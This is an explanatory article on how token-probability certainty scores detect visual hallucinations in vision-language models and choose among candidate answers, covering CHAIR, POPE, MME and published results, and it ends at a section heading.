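# Answer-token certainty and visual hallucination: what certainty predicts, and how it is used to choose among candidate answers

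## Token probabilities, visual hallucination and the two questions about certainty

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes an image as well as text and answers in text. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One measure of certainty is how strongly these probabilities favour one token over the rest. Certainty matters most at the answer token, the word such as "yes" or "four" that states the answer.

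Researchers use this certainty in two ways. They flag low-certainty answers as possible visual hallucinations, meaning output that the given image does not support. They also generate several candidate answers to the same question and keep the most certain one. These uses rest on different claims, and a score that works well for one can work badly for the other.

### From image to answer token

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder cuts the image into small square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Further layers mix information between the vectors, so that each reflects the whole image as well as its own patch. The connector then converts the vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the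 language model's representations of words.

LLaVA, the open model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), converted patch vectors into visual tokens with a single trained matrix. Qwen3-VL (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen Team, 2025) uses a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. Qwen3-VL turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 784 visual tokens, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025).

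Visual tokens usually come before the question's tokens, and the language model processes them all as one sequence, as in the models studied in *Look, Compare, Decide* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The model in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) instead keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence. Of its language model's 48 layers, 12 access the visual tokens separately and the other 36 process only text. Both designs output next-token probabilities, and neither forces those probabilities to depend on the image.

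The probabilities come from raw scores, one per token, called logits. A function named softmax converts the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Suppose the question is "Is there a bicycle in the image?" and the logits for the first token of the reply are 3 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "The", with all other tokens negligible. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, so a probability is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

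Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which here is "Yes". Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so "No" would come up about one time in nine. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlikely token can change the rest of the output. A complete output is called a decoding path.

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples many paths and keeps the most common final answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, calculate that a model that chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time needs 40 votes to reach 90% accuracy. If the model is right only 40% of the time, extra votes lower its accuracy. A plain vote also ignores certainty, so a path that ends in "four" counts the same whether "four" was slightly or much more probable than the alternatives.

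### What counts as a visual hallucination

Early research on visual hallucination dealt mainly with objects. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied captions that name objects absent from the image, and left the number, attributes and positions of objects to later work. The field has since widened, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, use "hallucination" for any generated text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image.

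An older distinction, from the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), is between captions that contradict the image, such as one describing a dog on a visibly empty sofa, and captions that can't be checked against it, such as one saying that an opaque jug contains wine. Both are visual hallucinations because the image supports neither. Answering "no" when asked whether a plainly visible object is present is also a visual hallucination.

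Not every wrong answer about an image is a hallucination in this sense. A model may recognise the Eiffel Tower correctly but give the wrong year for its completion. That is a factual error from memory, and closer attention to the photograph would not correct it. Reasoning errors are also different. Suppose a model is shown two price tags, €3 and €4, and is asked for the total. If it reads both tags correctly but adds them up to 8, it has made a reasoning error, whereas if it reads the second tag as €5 and answers 8, it has hallucinated. The final answer token is the same in both cases, which makes it hard to detect hallucination from that token alone.

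*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something that the picture implies but doesn't show outright, and 5% to abstract reasoning. The size of the second category suggests that misreading an image is often hard to separate from reasoning wrongly about it.

### CHAIR, POPE and MME

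Three tests recur in research on certainty and visual hallucination. The oldest is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It checks the objects that a caption names against those in the picture and yields two figures:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

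In one of their examples, the caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photo has no bench. The caption names a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRi is one third, and it counts as a full failure in CHAIRs. The scoring covers 80 kinds of object from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. A synonym list maps words such as "player" to "person", and an object counts as present if either the annotators' outlines or the human-written captions include it.

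CHAIR scores depend on how the prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and its captions grew by about 40%. Longer captions leave more room for errors, while a model that mentions almost nothing scores well. Recent work often asks for long captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, has models describe the image "in detail" in up to 512 tokens. CHAIR's word matching also makes errors. Chen and colleagues dropped "orange" from their analysis because the method repeatedly counted the colour as the fruit.

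Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid these troubles. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", six for each of 500 images, and half of them concern objects that are really there. The absent objects come from three selection rules, which make three versions of the test:

- Random: any object that is not in the image.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset but missing from this image.
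- Adversarial: missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones present.

The adversarial version is the hardest because it exploits models' tendency to report objects that often appear together. A captioning system described by Rohrbach and colleagues made this kind of error when it added a fork to its description of broccoli on a plate. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, was 88.7% accurate on the random version, 81.4% on the popular version and 74.4% on the adversarial version.

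The F1 score combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects it affirms. Because "yes" is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions, a program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 66.7, so a score in the sixties is not a good result. LLaVA got 67.0 on the adversarial questions, although it answered "yes" to 99.1% of them and was right on only 50.8%.

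*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 14 subtasks, ten on perception and four on what its designers call cognition, such as arithmetic and translation. Every image comes with two questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. The maximum is 200 per subtask, or 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition. Random guessing earns 75 per subtask on average.

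Qu and colleagues single out four perception subtasks for hallucination: existence, count, position and colour. Each has only 30 images, so one wrong answer on an otherwise correct image lowers the score by five points, and small differences between methods deserve little weight. The cognition subtasks mix misreadings with the other kinds of error.

POPE and MME are still used, for instance in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They suit the study of certainty because a yes/no reply has an obvious answer token, whereas a caption requires measuring certainty at each object word.

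### How often current models misread images

Current models are far better than those of 2023, but they still fail simple questions about images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. One question is how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

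The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When each had to be right on four tries at all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%. An automated judge attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception, most often misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounts (23%).

More reasoning did little to reduce errors on the vision questions. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on the mathematical and algorithmic families, but by 3.1 points on vision. The pattern of difficulty was reversed for people, who were most accurate on the vision questions. The models' error rates overstate everyday failure because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development.

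Most wrong answers came without a verbal warning. The reply expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Token probabilities are therefore a natural next place to look for signs of uncertainty.

The other detail is that roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Choosing among candidates can't help with those questions, because none of the answers is right. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four, so even a perfect method of choosing among four answers would add only 0.1 percentage points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 68.7% and 83.6%, so a perfect method would add 14.9 points. These totals include text questions.

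*HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports shared failures. Before an update added GPT-6 Astra, eight models all missed the same 461 of 2,876 items in all three runs. They all missed 61.8% of the counting items in every run.

### Across questions and within a question

Certainty can serve as a warning if, across different questions, uncertain answers are wrong more often than certain ones. A hospital could then have a person check the uncertain answers. Using certainty to choose between candidate answers to a single question instead assumes that the more certain candidate is the right one.

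An invented example shows how much these can differ. The numbers are certainties at the answer token, and the last column gives the answer the model returns under greedy decoding.

| Question | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the car? | red, 0.90 | orange, 0.93 | red |
| How many dogs are there? | two, 0.88 | three, 0.91 | two |
| Which way does the arrow point? | left, 0.32 | right, 0.35 | right |
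| How many keys are on the ring? | eight, 0.24 | seven, 0.28 | seven |

The two certainties in each row don't have to add up to one, because they come from different decoding paths, where different words come before the answer.

Among the greedy answers, the correct ones have certainties of 0.90 and 0.88 and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.28, so any threshold between 0.35 and 0.88 separates them. But in every row, the wrong candidate has a slightly higher certainty than the correct one. A program that kept the most certain candidate would therefore get all four questions wrong, while greedy decoding got two right.

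The score in the table mostly tracks how hard the question is. Difficulty is the same for both candidates, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and the small remaining difference favors the wrong one. The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Adding a different constant to each row leaves the choice within every question unchanged but can make the order across questions meaningless.

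Most published figures compare answers to different questions, or words from many captions. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly picked hallucination as more suspect than a randomly picked correct item. Guessing gives 50%, and the greedy answers in the table reach 100%. AUPRC is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations, averaged as the threshold for flagging loosens. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of all items that are hallucinations. In Chen and colleagues' captions, that share ranged from 15.1% to 26.2% depending on the model, so an AUPRC of 45% can be a decent result.

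Calibration is a different property, which *Certainty robustness* (2026) defines as the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Halving all its certainties would make the model poorly calibrated but would not change its AUROC.

None of these measures tests whether a score can separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, their AUROC is 95%. But they can't help choose among candidate answers to a question, because those candidates all have the same score.

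They propose their own measure, within-question discrimination. It is how often the correct response has the higher score, across all pairs of one correct and one wrong response to the same question. For the data in the table above, it is zero.

They found the same split in experiments on nine text-only language models. When a model rated its own answer by writing 0 or 1, the rating had the lowest calibration error of the four scores compared (0.005 after rescaling), but it favoured the correct response in only 52.2% of pairs. The probability the model gave the token "1" had six times the calibration error, but it favoured the correct response in 62.3% of pairs.

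## Ways to score certainty from token probabilities

A certainty score reduces the probabilities a model assigns across its whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, to one number. Most of these scores come from research on text-only language models, but they work the same way for VLMs.

### Scores at a single token

In the formulas below, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and log is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats.

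- **Top-token probability** = p₁. It needs one number per step.
- **Margin** = p₁ − p₂. It needs the two most likely tokens.
- **Entropy** H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ. It runs from 0, when one token has all the probability, to log V, when all tokens are equally likely. It needs the whole distribution.
- **Normalised first-token entropy** = 1 − H / log K. It uses only the K most likely tokens at the first token of the answer, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. A value of 1 means that one token has all the probability, and 0 means an even spread.
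- **Self-certainty** = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V pⱼ), averaged over every token of the output. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced it as a measure of how far the distribution is from uniform. It needs the whole vocabulary.

Papers can use the same name for different scores. "MSP" means top-token probability in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), but the probability of a complete answer in *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026).

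Commercial services often return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so users have to estimate entropy from a partial list. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns the missing probability to one extra token, which makes the entropy slightly too low. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of VLMs, rescales the probabilities of the top 20 tokens instead. Neither method works for self-certainty, which gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight.

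Margin, entropy and self-certainty depend only on the distribution at a step, not on which token the model wrote there. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.90 and "No" has 0.05, a path that samples "No" still has a margin of 0.85 at that step. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it always writes the most probable token. But if two candidate answers branch at the same position, these scores are identical for both there, and only the probability of the written token distinguishes them.

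### Where the scores disagree

In distribution A, two tokens have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. In distribution B, one token has a probability of 0.50 and five others have 0.10 each.

| Score | A | B | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | 0.52 | 0.50 | A, barely |
| Margin | 0.04 | 0.40 | B |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 1.50 | A |

The margin depends on how close the second most likely answer is to the top one, whereas entropy also reflects how many alternatives have substantial probability. Neither is exactly the probability that the answer is correct. If the probabilities were calibrated, the top answer would be correct 52% of the time in A and 50% in B, so the two cases would be almost equal for flagging errors.

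Self-certainty also ranks A higher, but the size of the gap depends on the probabilities of tokens the model will almost never write. Suppose the vocabulary has only six tokens and A gives 0.001 to each of the four it hardly uses. Self-certainty is then about 3.0 for A and 0.24 for B. If those four probabilities fall to one in a million, A's self-certainty rises to about 7.7, while its other scores barely change. These tiny probabilities can still be informative. Kang and colleagues compared several scores for choosing among sampled solutions to maths problems, and only self-certainty kept improving in accuracy up to 64 samples.

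For yes/no questions, it hardly matters whether certainty is scored by top-token probability (p₁), margin or entropy. If nearly all the probability is on "yes" and "no", the margin is 2p₁ − 1 and entropy falls steadily as p₁ rises from 0.5, so all three scores rank the answers in the same order. POPE's yes/no questions therefore can't show which score is best. The rankings can differ more for counts, colours and open questions, but mainly when certainty is low. When p₁ is 0.9, for example, the margin must be between 0.8 and 0.9.

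Published support for using the margin instead of plain probability is weak. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, illustrate it with one token at 0.6 and the next most likely at 0.55. This is impossible because the two add up to more than one. If the top token is at 0.6, the next can be at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.2. The paper also cites *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024), where the evidence is a footnote that describes plain probability as "slightly worse" and gives no figures.

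The differences between these scores look small on images. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports seven sets of results on AdVQA, a test of questions about images. In six of them, a maximum-probability score, token entropy and perplexity (defined below) had AUROCs within 0.02 of one another, all between 0.55 and 0.65. In the seventh, maximum probability reached 0.665 and the other two about 0.60.

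### Answers of several tokens

An answer such as "polar bear" takes more than one token, so a score has to combine several steps. For an answer of L tokens y₁ to y_L:

- **Sequence probability** = p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(y_L), where each probability takes the earlier tokens as given.
- **Perplexity** = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(yₗ)). Its lowest value, 1, means complete certainty.
- **Mean token entropy** = (1/L) Σ Hₗ, the average of the entropies at the answer's tokens.
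- **Margin over the answer span** = (1/L) Σ (p₁ − p₂), the average of the margins at the answer's tokens.

The first two need only the probabilities of the tokens written. Wang and Zhou introduced the last score to choose among decoding paths.

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. Four tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.66, lower than a single token at 0.7. Perplexity, where lower values mean greater certainty, reverses the order, with 1.11 for the long answer and 1.43 for the short one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw sequence probability for short answers and a length-adjusted version for long ones.

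Averaging doesn't remove the influence of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured this influence in the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. Longer translations looked less certain by sequence probability but more certain by perplexity and mean token entropy, although translation quality hardly changed with length. To correct for this, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the prediction. In arithmetic, longer solutions were wrong more often, so the method adds back the part of the trend that reflects accuracy.

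Length can also distort the tests that compare scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that some automatic graders, which mark an answer by its overlap with a reference text, tend to mark long answers wrong. Long answers also have low sequence probability, so this score appears to detect errors that may not exist. With these graders, answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score. With a language model as the grader, which agreed better with human judges, length ranked last.

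An average can also hide low certainty at the token that matters most. Suppose the answer is "60", split into the tokens "6" and "0", with a margin of 0.10 at the first and 0.98 at the second. The average of 0.54 suggests moderate certainty, even though "6" was only slightly more probable than the next most likely token. Using the lowest value in the answer avoids this problem. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), the minimum over the answer's tokens detected errors by the text model Mistral-7B-Instruct better than the mean did, with AUROCs of 0.75 against 0.68 on trivia and 0.71 against 0.51 on maths.

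If "2" and "20" start with the same token, the probability of "2" at the first step includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "20". *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) solves this problem by adding an end marker to each candidate and multiplying the candidate's probability by the marker's. "2, then stop" and "2, then 0, then stop" can't both happen, so their probabilities are comparable.

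### Synonyms

Suppose a VLM has to name the furniture in a photo and gives "sofa" 0.45, "couch" 0.43 and "chair" 0.12. The margin between the top two is only 0.02 and the entropy is 0.98 nats, so the answer looks very uncertain, even though 88% of the probability is on words for the same object. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) and gave the example of "computer" and "PC".

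When a program picks from a fixed list of options, synonyms outside the list can take probability from the right answer and make a wrong one win. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that synonyms can't change the choice if the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The certainty score can still be misleading, because the lost probability makes it too low even when the choice is right.

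For short answers, a partial fix is to add up the variants. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does this for "red" and "Red", with and without a leading space. Synonyms and paraphrases are harder to list in advance. Semantic entropy, from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), deals with them by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and calculating entropy over the groups:

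SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c

Grouping "sofa" and "couch" together lowers the entropy in the example from 0.98 to 0.37 nats. The method requires several runs of the model and a way to decide which answers are equivalent.

### Finding the answer in free text

All these scores depend on measuring the right tokens. The first token of a reply is the easiest to find, but it may not be part of the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option that text-only chat models chose in their written replies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama 2 7B and 13.2% with the 70B version. One cause was that models began their replies with pleasantries such as "Sure".

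Newer models still have very predictable openings. On a set of school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, according to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026). But forcing the model to start with less likely tokens hardly changed how often it got the right answer, so its certainty about the opening was a poor guide to whether the solution would be correct.

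Scoring the entire reply makes the certainty score less informative because it includes tokens that aren't part of the answer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small text model put its short answer in a marked field. Average log-probability over that field predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 over the full output. Nearly all their questions asked for a phrase from a given passage, which makes an answer easy to locate.

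Scoring only the tokens of the exact answer usually helps, but not on every task. Orgad and colleagues let models reply freely, then used a language model to extract the exact answer, such as "Hartford" from a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, taking the minimum score over only the answer's tokens raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 on trivia and from 0.51 to 0.71 on maths. On Winobias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.53.

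Other methods find the answer span with less computation. *SPOT-E* (2026) makes a VLM write "Final answer:" and measures entropy only on the tokens after it. For free-form replies, Wang and Zhou suggest either taking the last number or option mentioned, or appending "So the answer is" to the reply, letting the model continue, and looking for the continuation in the original text.

That search fails when the wording changes. In an example from Luo, Qiu and colleagues' *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), two decoding paths gave different answers when asked what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common. One was that they served as presidents, and the other was that they occupied the White House. Luo and colleagues therefore score the appended continuation itself. This always yields a span to score, but the model has often already written its answer by then, so the token probabilities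 may be high because it is repeating that answer. Welch and colleagues found a related problem in VLMs, whose answer-token scores became less reliable after written reasoning.

### Asking the model if its answer is correct

Another method avoids the span problem by asking a second question. The model receives the image, the question and its own answer, and has to say whether the answer is correct. The score is

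P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Asking the model whether an answer is correct takes one more run and the probabilities of two tokens. The reply is a single word however long the original answer was, and synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" no longer split the probability between them. Each candidate gets its own score, so the method can be used both to flag errors and to choose between answers.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a text-only version, P(True), with the options "True" and "False". Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. The score improved when the prompt also included five of the model's own sampled answers, especially for questions with short answers. One difficulty is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. In the tests by Orgad and colleagues,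 P(True) for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.66 on trivia but 0.45 on Winobias, worse than guessing.

### Gabriel and Wang's first-token study

In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested whether a single first-token score could replace repeated sampling. They gave three text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. The prompt asked for as few words as possible and no explanations, so the models usually began with the answer. Their program skipped punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first real answer token, then calculated normalised entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at that position.

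The main alternative score was semantic agreement, the share of ten additional answers that matched the greedy answer in meaning. Each model generated these answers at a temperature of 0.7, and a second model grouped them by meaning. Another language model judged whether the greedy answer was correct.

The table gives the AUROC of both scores. The p-value comes from a one-sided test of whether the first-token score is better, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

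| Questions | Model | First token | Semantic agreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.082 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | < 0.001 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.014 |
| Mean | | 0.820 | 0.793 | |

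The first-token score beat semantic agreement in all six model-dataset pairs, significantly in three. More than 40% of the total lead came from Mistral on PopQA, so Gabriel and Wang describe the score as matching semantic agreement while using about one eleventh of the compute to generate answers. Part of the lead may also come from finer resolution, since a share of ten samples can take only eleven values and leaves many ties. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did worse, with a mean AUROC of 0.700.

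The two scores carried much of the same information, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.76. Combining them raised AUROC by an average of 0.021 over the first-token score alone. Gabriel and Wang call this gain marginal, but it is nearly as large as the first-token score's 0.027 lead over semantic agreement. They also checked whether the score merely tracked answer length. When they controlled for correctness, its correlation with length was close to zero on PopQA but about −0.18 for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA.

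The study covers only short English trivia questions answered from memory, with no images. Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with sequence probability or P(True), and they tried only one value of K. They also warn that the score will miss confident falsehoods, where the model puts nearly all the probability on a wrong answer. The results concern flagging errors across questions and provide little evidence about choosing between answers to the same question, because candidates that branch at the first answer token all have the same entropy.

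Results for VLMs are mixed. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found that scores from token probabilities did poorly for all five VLMs on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that combine images with general knowledge. Its own sampling-based score reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80. But when Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B without written reasoning on four visual benchmarks, scores from the answer's token probabilities were often the best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

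## Evidence that uncertain tokens are hallucinated more often

Image captions provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can check every object a caption names against the photo and look up the model's certainty when it generated the word. Words for hallucinated objects tend to have lower certainty, but the tendency is moderate and looks weaker in newer models. In some tests with questions about images, it almost disappears.

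### Early captioning systems

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested the link between uncertainty and hallucination on four captioning systems that predate current VLMs. They trained the systems on MSCOCO photos and sorted the object words by the entropy at each word. In all four, the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy.

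They repeated the analysis for verbs, labelling by hand whether each verb suited the image. The table shows the percentage of unsuitable verbs at each level of entropy.

| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.99 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.27 | 3.39 | 1.92 | 6.58 |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.86 | 6.58 | 12.77 | 8.82 |
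| 3.2 to 4.0 | 15.71 | 12.07 | 17.24 | 12.00 |
| Over 4.0 | 31.03 | 22.03 | 25.53 | 43.75 |

Hallucination clearly rises with uncertainty, but the exact rates are not reliable. Xiao and Wang labelled only 400 captions per system, and the 43.75% rate could be as few as 7 verbs out of 16. Even at the highest entropies, more than half of the verbs were right. One reason is that an unusual picture can make a correct word uncertain. BUTD wrote "motorcycle" with an entropy of 0.58 for a motorcycle in a parking lot, but 4.80 for one covered in vines.

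High entropy can have two causes. Several words may describe the image equally well, which is uncertainty about the data (aleatoric uncertainty). Or the model may not have learned enough to choose between them, which is uncertainty about the model (epistemic uncertainty). To separate the two, Xiao and Wang trained several copies of each system and compared their predictions:

- **Data uncertainty** = the average of the copies' entropies.
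- **Model uncertainty** = the entropy of the copies' averaged prediction − data uncertainty.

They illustrate this with three copies and three possible tokens. If every copy gives each token a probability of one third, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.10 nats, all of it data uncertainty. If each copy instead gives 0.98 to a different token, the averaged prediction is the same, but each copy's entropy is only 0.11 nats, so the other 0.99 nats is model uncertainty.

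Model uncertainty predicted hallucinated objects better than data uncertainty did. Its correlation with hallucination ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 across the four systems, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for data uncertainty, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the token probabilities of a single VLM can't show how much several copies would disagree. In the second example, any one copy alone would show a certainty of 98%.

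Xiao and Wang also modified beam search, which extends several partial captions at once and keeps the best, to penalise uncertain continuations. This reduced hallucination, but partly because the captions described less of the image. With the heaviest penalty on model uncertainty, the share of hallucinated objects in BUTD's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also named 11% fewer objects. The heaviest penalty on data uncertainty lowered the share to 4.1%, but 28.4% of the captions became generic text such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

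The link was much stronger in a test without images, in which a model turned Wikipedia tables into sentences. Human judges found that 99.0% of the sentences in the lowest 5% by average entropy were faithful to the table, compared with 41.3% in the highest 5%.

In a second early study, this one of VLMs themselves, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that objects with higher uncertainty were more likely to be hallucinated, a link that Qu and colleagues also assert. The paper, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also introduces LURE, a correction method that finds suspect words using uncertainty, the object's position and the objects that usually appear with it, then rewrites the caption.

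Uncertainty alone did badly in a harder test. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) cites results on 200 images selected to provoke hallucinations, where the uncertainty score classified 50.6% of objects correctly. The precision and recall in the same table imply that about 55% of the objects belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have been more accurate.

### Certainty compared with position in the caption

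In a much larger test, Chen and colleagues had six open VLMs describe 5,000 MSCOCO photos in detail with greedy decoding, and used CHAIR to label each object they mentioned as hallucinated or not. They scored the first token of each object's first mention by its probability and by the entropy at that step. They did not test the margin.

They compared these two certainty scores with five scores that require access to the model's internal computations. The best of those five on average, SVAR, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. SVAR adds up the attention from the object word to the image, and a low total suggests that the object is hallucinated.

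They also tried a baseline that uses neither the image nor the model. It scores each object by its token position in the caption, treating later objects as more likely to be hallucinated. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | Token probability | Entropy | SVAR | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.722 | 0.736 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.811 | 0.834 |
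| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.665 | 0.685 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
| InternVL2 8B | 0.643 | 0.658 | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.654 | 0.673 | 0.762 | 0.722 |
| Mean | 0.703 | 0.719 | 0.813 | 0.797 |

Entropy averaged 0.719, which is clearly better than guessing, but counting tokens did better for every model. Entropy beat token probability for every model, though never by more than 0.02.

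AUPRC leads to a similar conclusion. Hallucinations made up 21.4% of the objects on average, and the mean AUPRC was 0.422 for entropy, 0.455 for position and 0.504 for SVAR. So objects flagged by entropy are about twice as likely to be hallucinated as objects flagged at random, but most of them are still correct.

Both certainty scores worked best on InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, and worst on the three newer model families. InstructBLIP is an outlier even for 2023, since the AUROC for entropy on the two LLaVA models from that year was only five to eight points higher than on the newer models. Entropy worked slightly better on two later releases, Qwen3.5 9B and InternVL3.5 8B, than on their predecessors, with AUROCs of 0.708 and 0.690.

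Labelling errors could account for part of the drop. For example, CHAIR may count the "phone" in "phone number" as an object. When Chen and colleagues had a language model remove such words, it discarded 10% to 15% of the labelled objects for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. Wrong labels make any score look worse, but removing them did not change how the scores compared.

The choice of photos matters more. On Objects365, a second collection of annotated images, the mean AUROC fell to 0.644 for entropy and 0.660 for position, so most of position's advantage over entropy disappeared. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, entropy reached 0.57 to 0.58, not far above guessing. All the VLMs tested were small open models, and the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

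### Position and repetition as confounders

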